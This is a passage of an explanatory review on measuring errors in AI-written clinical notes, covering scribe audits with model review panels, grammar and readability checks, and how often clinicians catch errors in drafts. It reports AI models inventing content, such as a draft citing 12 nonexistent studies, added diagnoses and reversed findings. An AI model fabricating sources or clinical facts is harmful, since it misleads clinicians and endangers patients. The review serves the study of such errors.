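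The team then wrote a rubric with examples of each grade and four steps to apply in order:

1. If the next clinician might do something different because of the error, it is critical.
2. If the error removes a safety net or creates a hidden risk, it is also critical.
3. If it only weakens the note as a record, it is supporting.
4. Otherwise it is peripheral.

A grader who can't decide between two grades chooses the lower one. In the ramipril note, "continue ramipril" is critical at the first step. Omitting the penicillin rash doesn't affect today's treatment, because the doctor is not prescribing an antibiotic, but the omission is critical at the second step. Under the major-or-minor rule, a reviewer thinking only of this visit could call the omission minor.

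Two models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 details when they used the rubric. The rubric doesn't explain all of that agreement, because the team had also changed the pair of graders and the set of details. When the team kept the original, harder design of matched details, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56. The rubric also made grades harsher. One company's models graded 51% of a set of 472 details as critical without it and 64% with it.

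Clinicians' grades were close to the models'. The physician who wrote the rubric regraded 20 errors from the audit, matching the models on 16 and grading the other four higher. A clinician not involved in the study matched them on nine of 12 and graded the other three lower. No grade differed by more than one step. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 77% of the audit's errors were critical and only one was peripheral, so nearly all the grading was a choice between two adjacent grades. Graders who assigned grades at random in those proportions would match about 65% of the time, compared with 78% for the clinicians.

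### An audit of three scribes

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Fifty-seven of the consultations were recorded British ones with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American visits, and the team wrote the other 40. One scribe produced two versions of each note, and a few notes were missing, so there were 565 notes in total.

The team used language models to find the errors and to judge them:

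1. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, searched every note 12 times. Eleven searches each looked for one known kind of mistake, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they proposed 13,678 suspected errors.
2. The same model rated how important each one was, and the team dropped 7,780 that it rated low. That left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each read the full note and transcript and tried to refute every suspected error. They had to reject it if they were uncertain.
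4. Both models rejected 4,663 and both accepted 423. They split on 812, and a third model, GPT-5.4, accepted 195 of those.

The panel kept 618 errors, about one in ten. They appeared in 177 notes, 31.3% of the total (interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

The team chose this share of notes as its main result partly because each note counts once however many errors it has, so duplicate findings can't inflate it. The 618 findings average 1.09 per note, but the team estimates that they represent only about 265 distinct mistakes, or 0.47 per note.

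The share of affected notes depends on the consultations: it was 43.4% for the British recordings and 13.5% for a small set of consultations that one researcher had written without knowing what traps the others contained. It also depends on what information the scribes received. Excluding the invented names, sexes and dates that a patient's record might have prevented lowers the share to 24.8% and changes the product with the most affected notes from C to B. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, partly because two received audio and the third received a transcript.

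The two clinicians who checked samples did not know what the panel had decided. The physician on the team upheld 20 of the 21 errors that the panel had kept and all nine that it had rated important but rejected. The independent clinician upheld all 12 kept errors and all four rejected ones. These checks suggest that most of the 618 errors are real, although the samples are small enough that the true share could be as low as about 76%. They also suggest that the panel rejected many real errors. It rejected 1,697 that it had rated important, and if half of those were real, the count would more than double. But the samples included no errors that the team knew to be false, so it is unclear whether these clinicians would have rejected one.

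Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but not in any of the three scribes. They have published the prompts, the findings and the code.

### The same suspected errors under two instructions

The team then measured how much of the result came from the instruction given to the panel. They drew 115 of the notes, with their 1,295 suspected errors, and had Claude Opus 5 judge them again under a different instruction, keeping the model, settings and evidence the same.

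Under the strict instruction, the model was to reject a suspected error "if at all defensible". Acceptable defences included normal documentation habits, justified clinical inference and a lack of clinical importance. Under the lenient instruction, the model was to identify what an informal reviewer would want corrected before signing the note, even if it was minor or arguable. "Strict" refers to the standard for confirming an error, so the strict instruction favours the scribe.

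| Reviewer and instruction | Errors upheld | Share upheld | Notes with an error | Omissions among upheld errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Full panel, strict | 134 | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

Under the lenient instruction, the model changed its verdict on 902 suspected errors, always from rejected to upheld. Random variation between runs would have changed some verdicts in the other direction. Depending on the instruction, a buyer could therefore read an honest report that 28% or 97% of the same notes contain an error.

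The results also depended on which model reviewed the notes. With the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Adding a second model and a tiebreak to Claude's review changed the share of notes found to have errors by no more than about one percentage point.

A company that develops documentation software found a similar effect in its own notes. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), a language model checked the claims in notes from 100 consultations. When its instructions counted a claim as a hallucination unless it was directly stated, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. When they allowed reasonable clinical inference, and the model could look up medical terms and drug names, the rate was 9.1%. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%. The researchers conclude that the second method is right because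 it matches the humans, but similar rates don't show that the model and the humans flagged the same claims.

### Why omission's share of errors varies

Published studies disagree widely about how many scribe errors are omissions:

| Study | How reviewers looked for errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Twelve searches by a model, then the strict panel | 23% |
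| Biro and colleagues, product B | Residents checked notes of scripts they had just read aloud | 54% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Reviewers graded notes against a rubric for each case | 76% |
| Biro and colleagues, product A | As for product B | 83% |
| *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* | Reviewers compared notes with a checked transcript | 84% |
| *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* | Two experts checked notes against a list of key elements | 86% |

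The panel's strictness partly explains the low figure at the top. The panel upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. Anyone can check whether a transcript mentions smoking, but whether a note needed a detail is a matter of judgement, and reviewers told to reject a suspected error whenever the note is defensible will usually reject suspected omissions. If the panel had upheld omissions at the same rate as fabrications, omissions would have been the largest class of error.

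Fox and colleagues argue that differences between review methods alone could produce the whole spread in omission's share of errors among the human studies, but their data support a more modest claim. When different reviewers and instructions were applied to identical suspected errors, omission's share ranged from 22% to 34%, or about 12 percentage points. The human studies they compare span 32 points. They note that the ratios of highest to lowest share are similar (1.5 and 1.6), but the gap in points is nearly three times as large among the human studies. Products also differ, since the two in Biro's study were 29 points apart with the same reviewers.

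The search for errors probably matters as much as the judging of them. Omissions made up only about 31% of the suspected errors in the re-reviewed sample, so even a reviewer who upheld every suspected error would have reported 31% omissions. A human with a checklist of what the note should contain tends to find omissions more readily, because every missing item counts as an error, while an invented detail that is not on the list is easier to overlook.

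The unit of counting also affects the error totals. Omissions make up 90% of the faulty sentences that Asgari's doctors marked. Patients and doctors often need several sentences to establish one fact, so one missing fact can count several times.

The two studies with the most similar results used the same denominator. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians assessed AI drafts from their own clinics and reported accidental omissions in 18%. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of their notes. The similarity may be a coincidence, since a physician who remembers the visit and a panel told to refute every complaint apply very different standards.

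### Strict and lenient standards

A strict standard produces a list of errors that a vendor will find hard to challenge, which is useful in a public accusation or a contract dispute. It also helps a developer who has time to fix only a few faults and wants to avoid working on complaints that turn out to be matters of taste.

The weakness of panel review is that it removes some kinds of serious error almost entirely from the count. The panel upheld only 4.5% of complaints that a note recorded a plan or possibility as done or definite, the lowest rate of any category. Yet two groups of this kind among the upheld errors had 46 findings, 44 of them critical. They included a heart tracing recorded as performed when nobody had booked it yet.

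A lenient standard for upholding complaints is closer to what clinicians do when they read a note before signing it, and the two clinicians who checked the panel's rejections agreed with the lenient view every time. It also catches small faults that could become serious with another patient. But a standard under which 97% of notes are faulty does little to distinguish products. Under the strict instruction, the panel upheld complaints about the worst product 4.5 times as often as complaints about the best. Under the lenient one, the ratio fell to 1.2 and two products swapped places in the ranking.

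The strict instruction also combines the judgement of whether an error is real with the judgement of whether it matters. When a model reviewed 40 omissions that the panel had rejected, it attributed 17 of the rejections to the missing fact being unimportant. An evaluator could instead use a lenient standard to decide what counts as an error, grade severity separately, and report both the total number of errors and the number that are critical. This relies more on the severity grades, so it works only if graders apply them consistently.

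Reviewers need a separate rule for inference. *Beyond Literal Summarization* defends notes that name a likely diagnosis the doctor never said aloud. If a patient describes burning stomach pain and months of ibuprofen, a working diagnosis of peptic ulcer is normal documentation, and a scribe that avoided all inference would write poorer notes. But the doctor may have had another diagnosis in mind. Four of the seven products in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* added a diagnosis that the clinician had not proposed, typically a benign enlarged prostate. A standard that accepts any reasonable inference might pass all four. Adding a diagnosis can also have legal consequences. Fox and colleagues report that Australia's regulator treats a scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis the clinician did not state. A safer rule would accept a different word for what the doctor said, such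 as a generic drug name for a brand name, and would log an unstated diagnosis in a separate category for the doctor to confirm.

### What a report has to state

Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, argue that without standardised measurement nobody can compare scribes or follow one over time. According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England already tells organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, but it supplies no standard for calculating one. Until a standard exists, two rates are comparable only if both reports state:

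- what counts as one error, and whether several reports of the same mistake count once
- the raw counts and the denominator, so that readers can calculate other rates
- which consultations the team used, when the product wrote the notes, and whether it had the patient's record
- how reviewers searched, and which kinds of error they did not look for
- the exact review standard, including its rules on inference and on facts recorded in the wrong section
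- who reviewed the notes, or which version of which model, and how often reviewers agreed before anyone settled their differences
- the severity rule, and whether the team left out minor errors before counting

Fox and colleagues cite a vendor that advertises a 90.2% rate of capturing clinical information but counts an omission as a defect only if it is major or critical. Their audit did not look for stigmatizing language or errors in drug names and codes, and they warn that the absence of such errors from the results does not mean their rate was zero.

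Even a complete report can be based on too few notes. The share in the re-reviewed sample of 115 notes was within four percentage points of the full audit's, but its confidence interval ran from 20.5% to 36.6%. A hospital that tested two scribes on samples of that size, using the same consultations and reviewers, could not reliably distinguish products whose true rates differed by ten percentage points.

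## Automated grammar and language checks

Language checks look only at the document itself, not at the source record. They cover five properties of a text:

- spelling, or whether each word exists ("losratan" does not)
- syntax, or whether the words fit together ("the patient report a cough" does not)
- punctuation
- style, such as wordiness, clumsy phrasing or an unsuitable tone
- readability, an estimate of how hard the text is to read, usually calculated from the lengths of its words and sentences

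Factual correctness is separate from grammatical correctness. "The patient report a dry cough" is ungrammatical but true of the woman in the ramipril example. Occasionally a language error is also a factual one. For example, adding a comma to "No chest pain" gives "No, chest pain", which means the opposite.

### Rules, trained models and prompts

LanguageTool, an open-source, rule-based checker, splits a text into sentences and words, labels each word with its part of speech and searches for known patterns. According to LanguageTool's *development overview*, the rules describe errors rather than correct sentences. A simple rule in LanguageTool's rule editor flags "bed" followed by "English", because the writer probably meant "bad English". Each match returns a message, suggested replacements and the rule behind it, so the user can see why LanguageTool flagged the text. The same version always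 gives the same text the same flags. LanguageTool misses any error that no rule describes. A person also needs to check its suggestions, because the right one may not come first. For "There is a bok on the table", the documentation of language-tool-python, which runs the checker from Python programs, lists "BOK" first, "OK" second and "book" third.

Neural correctors learn from pairs of faulty and corrected sentences. Some choose an edit for each word from a fixed list, while others rewrite the whole sentence. They usually return corrected text without an explanation, and another program has to compare it with the original to list the changes. Researchers judge these systems by precision, the share of changes that are right, and recall, the share of faults that the system corrects. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) reports results on a standard set of student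 writing. GECToR, which picks edits from a list, has a precision of 81% and a recall of 53%. FLAN-T5 XXL, a much larger model that rewrites the sentence, reaches 79% and 69%.

A developer can also simply prompt a general language model to find faults and give a reason for each. The usual problem is over-correction, meaning changes to text that was already right. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, gave seven models a plain instruction to fix all grammatical and spelling errors. One small model, Qwen3-8B, had a precision of 45% and a recall of 47%. When they told it to make only minimal edits, precision rose to 56% and recall fell to 28%. The usual summary score weights precision more heavily than recall:

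F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

By this measure the model improved slightly, from 45.6 to 46.7, although it now missed nearly three-quarters of the faults. The weighting suits a program that changes a clinical document without human review, since a wrong change could do harm. For a program that only flags faults for a person to check, more false alarms are acceptable if it misses fewer faults.

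Newer models do much better. With a refined prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.3, compared with 78.7 for the best single model trained specifically for the task. Karpo and Chernodub also found that models over-corrected less when they received several sentences at once. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to keep only the changes that appear in enough separate runs of the model.

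### Shorthand, drug names and missing verbs

These scores come mostly from essays, and clinical notes are written very differently. The first four sentences of the ramipril note, such as "Chest clear", have no main verb. A checker designed for full sentences could flag all four as ungrammatical and pass the fifth, which contains the dangerous "continue ramipril".

Spelling checkers have trouble with drug names. *Synthetic4Health*, a project that generates artificial clinical letters, used a general-purpose tool that correctly repaired "healhty" but could mistake clinical terms for misspellings unless the software protected them first. Real records also contain words run together and terms missing from ordinary dictionaries. For this reason, *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation* used the language model Mixtral to clean up hospital text. The prompt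 dealt with spelling, but Mixtral often changed the grammar too.

Shorthand is even riskier, because a model may expand it wrongly. On a German prescription, "n3" refers to the package size. In a study described below, which used psychiatric notes, a model turned "Escitalopram 20mg n3" into an instruction to take the antidepressant three times a day.

### Ten faults in 1,000 sentences

Even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose that 1,000 sentences contain 10 real faults, and that a checker detects 90% of faults but wrongly flags 5% of correct sentences:

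| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sentences | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Correct sentences | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of about 58 flags are correct, a precision of 15%. At 29 sentences per note, the average in Asgari and colleagues' study, clinicians would see five flags in every three notes but only one correct flag in roughly every four, and many would soon stop reading them.

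If the checker caught all 10 faults, its precision would rise only to 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise it to 48%. Precision also depends on how common faults are. If the same checker were used on students' essays in which 200 of 1,000 sentences were faulty, 82% of its flags would be right. A precision figure is therefore of little use to a clinic unless the test documents had about the same proportion of faulty sentences as the clinic's own.

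A radiology study measured how often automated flags were correct, although its flags concerned content, such as contradictions within a report. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, ran 1,000 ordinary hospital reports through a language model with a single prompt. It flagged 192, and doctors confirmed an error in 12 of them (6%). Many false alarms came from trivial mismatches, such as a date in the heading that differed from one in the text. The researchers then used a small model to strip out headings, a larger one to list possible errors, and a separate prompt to re-examine each possible error. This version flagged 88 reports, 14 of them correctly (16%). If a reviewer costs $3 per report, the total cost falls from $586 to $270. The doctors checked only flagged reports, so the number of errors both versions missed is unknown.

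Training a model for the task can help more. *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025) tested models on errors of negation, left and right, change over time and transcription. Two radiologists both confirmed errors in 99 of 200 flagged reports. The flag rates and source reports differed from Kim's, so the gap between 50% and 16% doesn't isolate the effect of training.

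### Dictionaries and severity flags

Custom dictionaries reduce false alarms on drug names and local abbreviations. LanguageTool lets users manage personal word lists, as API Evangelist's *LanguageTool HTTP API* describes. But a longer dictionary also makes the checker miss some mistakes. Hydralazine lowers blood pressure and hydroxyzine is an antihistamine, so a checker that knows both names will accept either in the other's place. A checker that knows cetirizine would likewise have missed the error when a scribe recorded the skin cream Cetraben as cetirizine. A developer could limit this by checking each drug name against the patient's medication list, but that goes beyond a language check because it compares the document with the source record.

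Liu's design also includes severity flags, which sort the alarms but don't make them more accurate. Software might put anything involving a drug, dose, unit or negation first and leave commas and spacing for later. But if it graded severity by error type alone, it would rank the comma in "No, chest pain" near the bottom as a punctuation error, even though that comma can reverse the meaning.

There is little evidence that either remedy helps on clinical text. The letters project shows that clinical terms need protection, but it does not measure how many false alarms a dictionary prevents.

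### An audit of 28 German cancer guidelines

The fullest test of language checking on medical documents used text written by people. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (Knauer, Greß and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 audit of 28 recently updated guidelines from Onkopedia, the official portal of the German-speaking societies for blood diseases and cancer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read each guideline and listed suspected errors, which OpenAI's o4-mini-high then verified and filtered. Two raters independently checked all the models' output and settled their differences by discussion.

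The categories of language fault were grammar and punctuation, medical typos, general typos, inconsistencies and others. The median guideline had 16.5 faults, and half of the guidelines had between 13.8 and 20.3. Most faults were grammatical errors, but some were misspelt names of diseases or chemotherapy regimens. The guidelines averaged 21,441 tokens (pieces of words), so there was about one fault per 1,300 tokens, even though specialists had already reviewed and published these documents.

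The raters graded content errors as irrelevant, light, moderate or severe. Most guidelines contained errors, and several errors were moderate, but none was severe. One was a faulty formula for the Sokal score, which estimates risk in chronic myeloid leukaemia. It could have put a high-risk patient in the low-risk group and changed their first treatment. Another guideline described a drug's use as off-label after regulators had approved it. Patient records would not have helped with either error, because the formula and the approval are public knowledge that a model may have learned.

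Checking the flags took 10 to 15 minutes per guideline, and the models cost less than $0.50. Knauer and colleagues describe the precision as high but do not report how many flags the raters rejected, so their result cannot be compared with Kim's 16%. No one searched the guidelines for errors the models missed. The study also did not compare the models with an ordinary spelling checker, which might have caught many of the typos for free.

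The results may not carry over to AI-written notes, which are much shorter and probably contain fewer typos. The same study found different kinds of errors in AI-written text. The researchers had the same two models draft an update to a guideline on a rare lymphoma, and the drafts looked plausible. But the OpenAI model's draft cited 12 studies that did not exist and took the wrong data from real ones in 15 places. In the first half of the document, 11 of the 13 results it quoted were correct, compared with 5 of 13 in the second half.

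### Readability formulas

Two common formulas estimate the years of schooling a reader needs:

Flesch-Kincaid grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

SMOG grade = 3.13 + 1.043 × √(30 × words of three or more syllables / sentences)

Flesch-Kincaid averages over every word, while SMOG counts only the long ones, so a revision can improve one score and barely change the other. For example, in *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines* (Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2026), GPT-4 simplified 20 British guidelines, used mainly by nurses, on giving injectable medicines. The average SMOG grade fell from 12.3 to 12.0, which was statistically significant, and the average Flesch-Kincaid grade fell from 12.1 to 12.0, which was not, though both changes are tiny. Drug names probably limit how far rewriting can lower the scores, since a guideline on levetiracetam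 has to keep repeating a six-syllable word.

Three intensive care pharmacists compared the versions. They found the revised one easier to understand in 43% of ratings and the original easier in 18%. At least one pharmacist found that the revision had omitted content in 30 of the 153 subsections, changed the meaning in 18 and added content in 7. One revision turned "hypotension" into "hypertension", and another turned "mg/mL" into "mg". A spelling checker would not flag these errors because all the words and units are valid.

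An automatic measure of similarity in meaning also gave no warning, scoring the revised guidelines between 0.88 and 0.96 out of 1 against the originals. The pharmacists missed changes too. Their agreement on changes of meaning was 0.92 by Gwet's AC1, which runs high when errors are rare, but 16 of the 18 changes were noticed by only one of the three pharmacists, and none by all three.

*LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* compared a prompt that included an expert's text as a style example with one that didn't. With the example, letters by Llama 3.3 scored as slightly easier on a German readability formula but slightly harder on a neural measure of complexity. At the same time, the number of letters with at least one critical error rose from 5 of 25 to 10 of 25, partly because the model copied drugs and trial names from the example into other patients'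 letters. With so few letters, the increase could be chance, but the copied drugs were real errors.

Ordinary language mistakes made up 40 of the 108 errors that the oncologists in that study found under the prompt without an example. Generated text therefore still needs language checks, at least in German.

Readability formulas also predict patients' opinions poorly. *Readability of chatbot responses in prostate cancer and urological care* found that chatbot answers scored as difficult, yet 83% to 90% of patients' ratings of their clarity were favourable, and the two measures were not correlated. Patients can also think they have understood a text when they haven't, so a developer who wants to know whether they understand a letter would have to ask them what they need to do after reading it.

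### Better sentences with worse content

In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (2026), Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, to rewrite 63 psychiatric notes for patients. The psychiatrists on the team thought the new versions were much more fluent and accessible, but the team did not measure readability. They counted 134 errors in 20 of the notes, 55 of them speculation. Agreement between the three raters was modest (alpha 0.64), so the exact count is uncertain.

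Many of the errors arose from the rewriting itself. A clipped note can leave out who did what, but a full sentence needs a subject and a verb, so the model had to supply them. One note recorded that a patient struggled to set boundaries with her mother, without naming the patient as the subject. The model attributed the struggle to the patient's father. Another note said that a patient "sleeps [feels like it, doesn't look at the clock]", meaning that she felt she was sleeping. The model wrote that she sleeps but feels as if she doesn't. It also changed "no suicidality", which covers thoughts, intentions and behaviour, to a statement about thoughts alone. The rewritten notes were 39% longer on average, and the model had invented some of the added content.

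In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 questions for cataract patients, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by revising GPT-4o's drafts. The surgeons found the drafts polished and mostly accurate, but long, formal and written like a textbook. The drafts averaged 335 characters after the surgeons edited them by hand, compared with 90 for answers they wrote themselves. Deletions were the most common edit (63), well ahead of corrections (27).

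Other surgeons, who did not know how each answer had been produced, rated the draft-based answers higher for accuracy and completeness. But one draft told patients that no needle goes into the eye during surgery, and a surgeon had to change "No" to "Yes". Nine of the hand-edited answers had informal phrasing, punctuation errors or grammatical mistakes. A grammar checker would have flagged some of the doctors' own improvements and missed the error about the needle.

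### Two sentences with identical scores

In the ramipril consultation, the patient had no fever. Consider two sentences that a scribe might write:

- The patient has had no fever.
- The patient has had a fever.

Both sentences have correct spelling, punctuation and grammar. Each has six words and eight syllables, which gives a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 2.5, and no words of three or more syllables, which gives a SMOG grade of 3.1. But only one is true, and the false one could lead the doctor to look for an infection. "Patient no have fever" would score worse on grammar than either sentence but would be safer than the false one.

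Whether software can find a fault from the text alone depends on where the evidence for it lies:

| Fault | Example | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Word that does not exist | "losratan" | The document and a dictionary with drug names |
| Faulty grammar | "The patient report a cough" | The document |
| Excessive length or hard words | A textbook-like answer to a patient | The document, and a decision about who will read it |
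| Contradiction within the text | "Chest clear" and, later, "crackles in both lungs" | The document and a person or model that follows its meaning |
| Wrong general fact | A faulty risk formula | The document and medical knowledge |
| Wrong word that also exists | Cetirizine for Cetraben | The source record |
| Reversed finding | "The patient has had a fever" | The source record |
| Missing fact | No mention of the penicillin rash | The source record |

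Grammar checkers and readability formulas cover the first three rows. Checking the next two requires a reader with medical knowledge or a language model acting as a reviewer, but not the patient's record. For the last three, a contradiction elsewhere in the document may reveal an error, but a consistent, well-written document contains no such clue.

Running the language checks first keeps clinicians from spending time on punctuation. Developers should count language errors separately from content errors. The software should suggest changes for a person to accept. If it rewrites the text itself, as GPT-4 did with the injection guidelines, someone has to compare the new document with the source record again.

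## Errors that clinicians miss when they review drafts

Comparing a draft with its source record removes an error only if the reviewer notices it. Reviewer sensitivity is the share of the real errors in a document that a reviewer finds:

sensitivity = errors found / (errors found + errors missed)

A doctor who corrects "continue ramipril" but overlooks "non-smoker" and the missing penicillin rash has found one error in three, a sensitivity of 33%.

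### Why the errors have to be known

An error log shows only the errors that reviewers found, and in ordinary notes nobody knows how many they missed. Adding a second reviewer doesn't settle how many there were. Fox and colleagues cite a study from five countries in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Either the clinicians missed most of the errors or the software raised many false alarms, and the percentages alone don't show which.

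The overlap between two reviewers' flags gives a rough estimate of their sensitivity and of the total number of errors. In the earlier example of 100 sentences, each reviewer flagged six, with two in common. If every flag was right and the reviewers worked independently, reviewer A found two of the six errors that B found, so A's sensitivity was about a third and the notes contained about 18 errors. But reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones, which increases the overlap and makes both look more sensitive than they are.

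A more reliable method is to plant errors. Researchers take a correct document, add or remove known facts, and count how many of the changes reviewers notice. Correct documents are hard to obtain. Fox and colleagues had language models compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts, and the models found at least one material discrepancy in every note. They found an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other, though no human checked these counts and they are probably too high. Removing a fact is also difficult, because 32% of the 1,791 facts the team examined appeared in more than one place in the corrected notes. Only 71 of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact passed the team's checks.

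Sensitivity, the share of errors that a reviewer catches, is also different from accuracy. Each text in MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts, has one error or none. According to Fox and colleagues, two physicians correctly judged whether a text had an error 81% and 69% of the time. These accuracy figures include the error-free texts that the physicians correctly passed, so they do not measure sensitivity.

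### Review as a measurement and review at sign-off

The doctors who checked notes for Asgari and colleagues had training, a written procedure, the transcript, and no other task than finding errors. A doctor signing a note at the end of a clinic remembers the visit, which is an advantage, but may be behind schedule and may never open the transcript. The same person could easily have a high sensitivity in the first setting and a low one in the second. The first kind of review measures the drafts. What reaches the patient's record depends on the second kind too:

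errors left per note = errors per draft × (1 − sensitivity at sign-off)

An AI scribe that makes fewer errors can still leave more of them in the final record if its users catch a smaller share. Suppose one scribe makes 0.4 errors per note and its users catch 80% of them, which leaves 0.08 per note. Another makes only 0.2, but its users have come to trust it and catch 40%, which leaves 0.12.

Hospitals rarely know how often clinicians miss errors in drafts. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, point out that studies of AI scribes in use have mostly measured time and workload, not whether clinicians catch errors. They also found no study of whether trainee doctors notice the errors in the notes they sign.

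### Planted errors in replies to patients

Besides their audit of two scribes, Biro and colleagues ran a study in 2025 in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians missed about two-thirds to three-quarters of the objective errors and about the same share of the omissions.

The similar rates for the two kinds of error are surprising. O'Kane and colleagues suggest that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. Physicians might miss more omissions in notes than in messages, because they can check a short reply against the patient's question but have to recall a whole conversation to find what a visit note lacks.

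Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, report a higher figure from a preliminary study of 75 clinician reviews of AI-written summaries. Without help, clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified these omissions, which nobody had planted, by marking the important source sentences that a summary lacked, so the figure depends on which sentences the model marked as important. On summaries of hospital stays, the model's labels matched clinicians' labels with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.80, against 0.85 between two clinicians. On visit notes the scores were 0.66 and 0.72. The model's list of omissions was therefore nearly as good as a second clinician's, but still less reliable than a list of known errors. Fox and colleagues call the 50.4% an optimistic upper bound.

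### Three minutes per edit in New York

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied editing under time pressure in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. A hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. For 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health, the team paired the hospital course written by physicians with one generated by a tool built into the record system. Ten residents had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to improve each text, without knowing who or what had written it. Eight senior hospital doctors then compared the edited pairs, with two doctors judging each pair.

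Residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. The senior doctors rated the edited AI versions as more complete, but also as containing slightly more confabulations, the study's term for hallucinations and other erroneous entries. On a scale from −10 to 10, where 5 meant "slightly better", the average difference in confabulations was about 1 point in the physicians' favour. The senior doctors saw no difference in confabulations in 129 of the 200 comparisons, rated the physicians' version better in 52 (only slightly better in 43 of these), and rated the AI's better in 19.

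Small and colleagues interpret the lighter editing as a sign that the AI drafts were better to begin with. It could equally mean that residents overlooked errors in them. The study can't distinguish the two because nobody counted the errors in the drafts before editing. The comparison was also uneven. The hospital expects physicians to correct the hospital course before discharge, so someone who knew the patient had probably already checked the human text, whereas a resident spent three minutes on the AI text.

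Some of the confabulations had a technical cause that no longer applies. Models then could not process the record of a whole stay at once, so the tool summarised summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. The senior doctors attributed many of the errors to wrong sequences and awkward wording. The team also admits its time limits may have been too tight.

### A randomised trial in Kyoto

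In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 21 eye doctors and trainees at Kyoto University Hospital to edit AI drafts or to write from scratch with the same templates. The 17 who completed the tasks each wrote a discharge summary and a referral letter for six simulated patients. They had no time limit, and the researchers measured how long the work took. The drafts came from CocktailAI, which the university department had developed with a company. Specialists who did not know which group had written each document rated it from 0 to 10, and also rated the unedited drafts.

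| | Edited AI draft | Written from scratch | Unedited AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 7.8 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Referral letter | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

Editing improved the drafts. The edited versions also scored higher than documents doctors wrote themselves, although in the main analysis this difference was statistically significant only for referral letters. Editing a draft was 59 seconds faster than writing a summary from scratch, which took about seven and a half minutes, and 53 seconds slower than writing a letter from scratch, which took just under three. Neither difference was significant, and the interval for summaries ran from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower.

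These ratings do not give a sensitivity either, because a draft can gain two points whether the doctor removed an invented finding or rewrote stiff sentences. Only one specialist rated each case, so the team could not measure agreement between raters. The specialists also correctly guessed 76% of the time that a summary had been written from scratch, so the blinding only partly worked.

The trial is still good evidence that review is worth doing. The New York result doesn't contradict it, because the Kyoto editors had no time limit and worked on simulated cases, while the New York editors had three minutes for real ones.

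### A scribe pilot in California

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covers a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts from their own visits. They recorded omissions, hallucinations, bias, and details the scribe had included by mistake or attributed to the wrong person. They also rated each error's potential for harm from 0 to 5. The paper reports that 337 of the 356 drafts (94.7%) were free of significant errors.

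"Significant" here means a rating of 4 or 5. Physicians gave a 3 to a note that wrongly listed methadone among a patient's drugs, and to another that contradicted the plan by adding an instruction to increase a dose if symptoms improved. Each draft would count among the 94.7% if it had no worse error. Only 68% of the drafts had no recorded concerns.

The percentage also covers only errors that physicians noticed. They usually assessed a draft a few hours after the visit (median 3.9 hours), from memory, without a recording. They found a serious error in 19 drafts (5.3%). If they noticed half of the drafts with serious errors, the true share would be 10.7%, and if they noticed a third, it would be 16%. The sample was also selective, since the physicians were volunteers and most assessed fewer than the 20 drafts requested.

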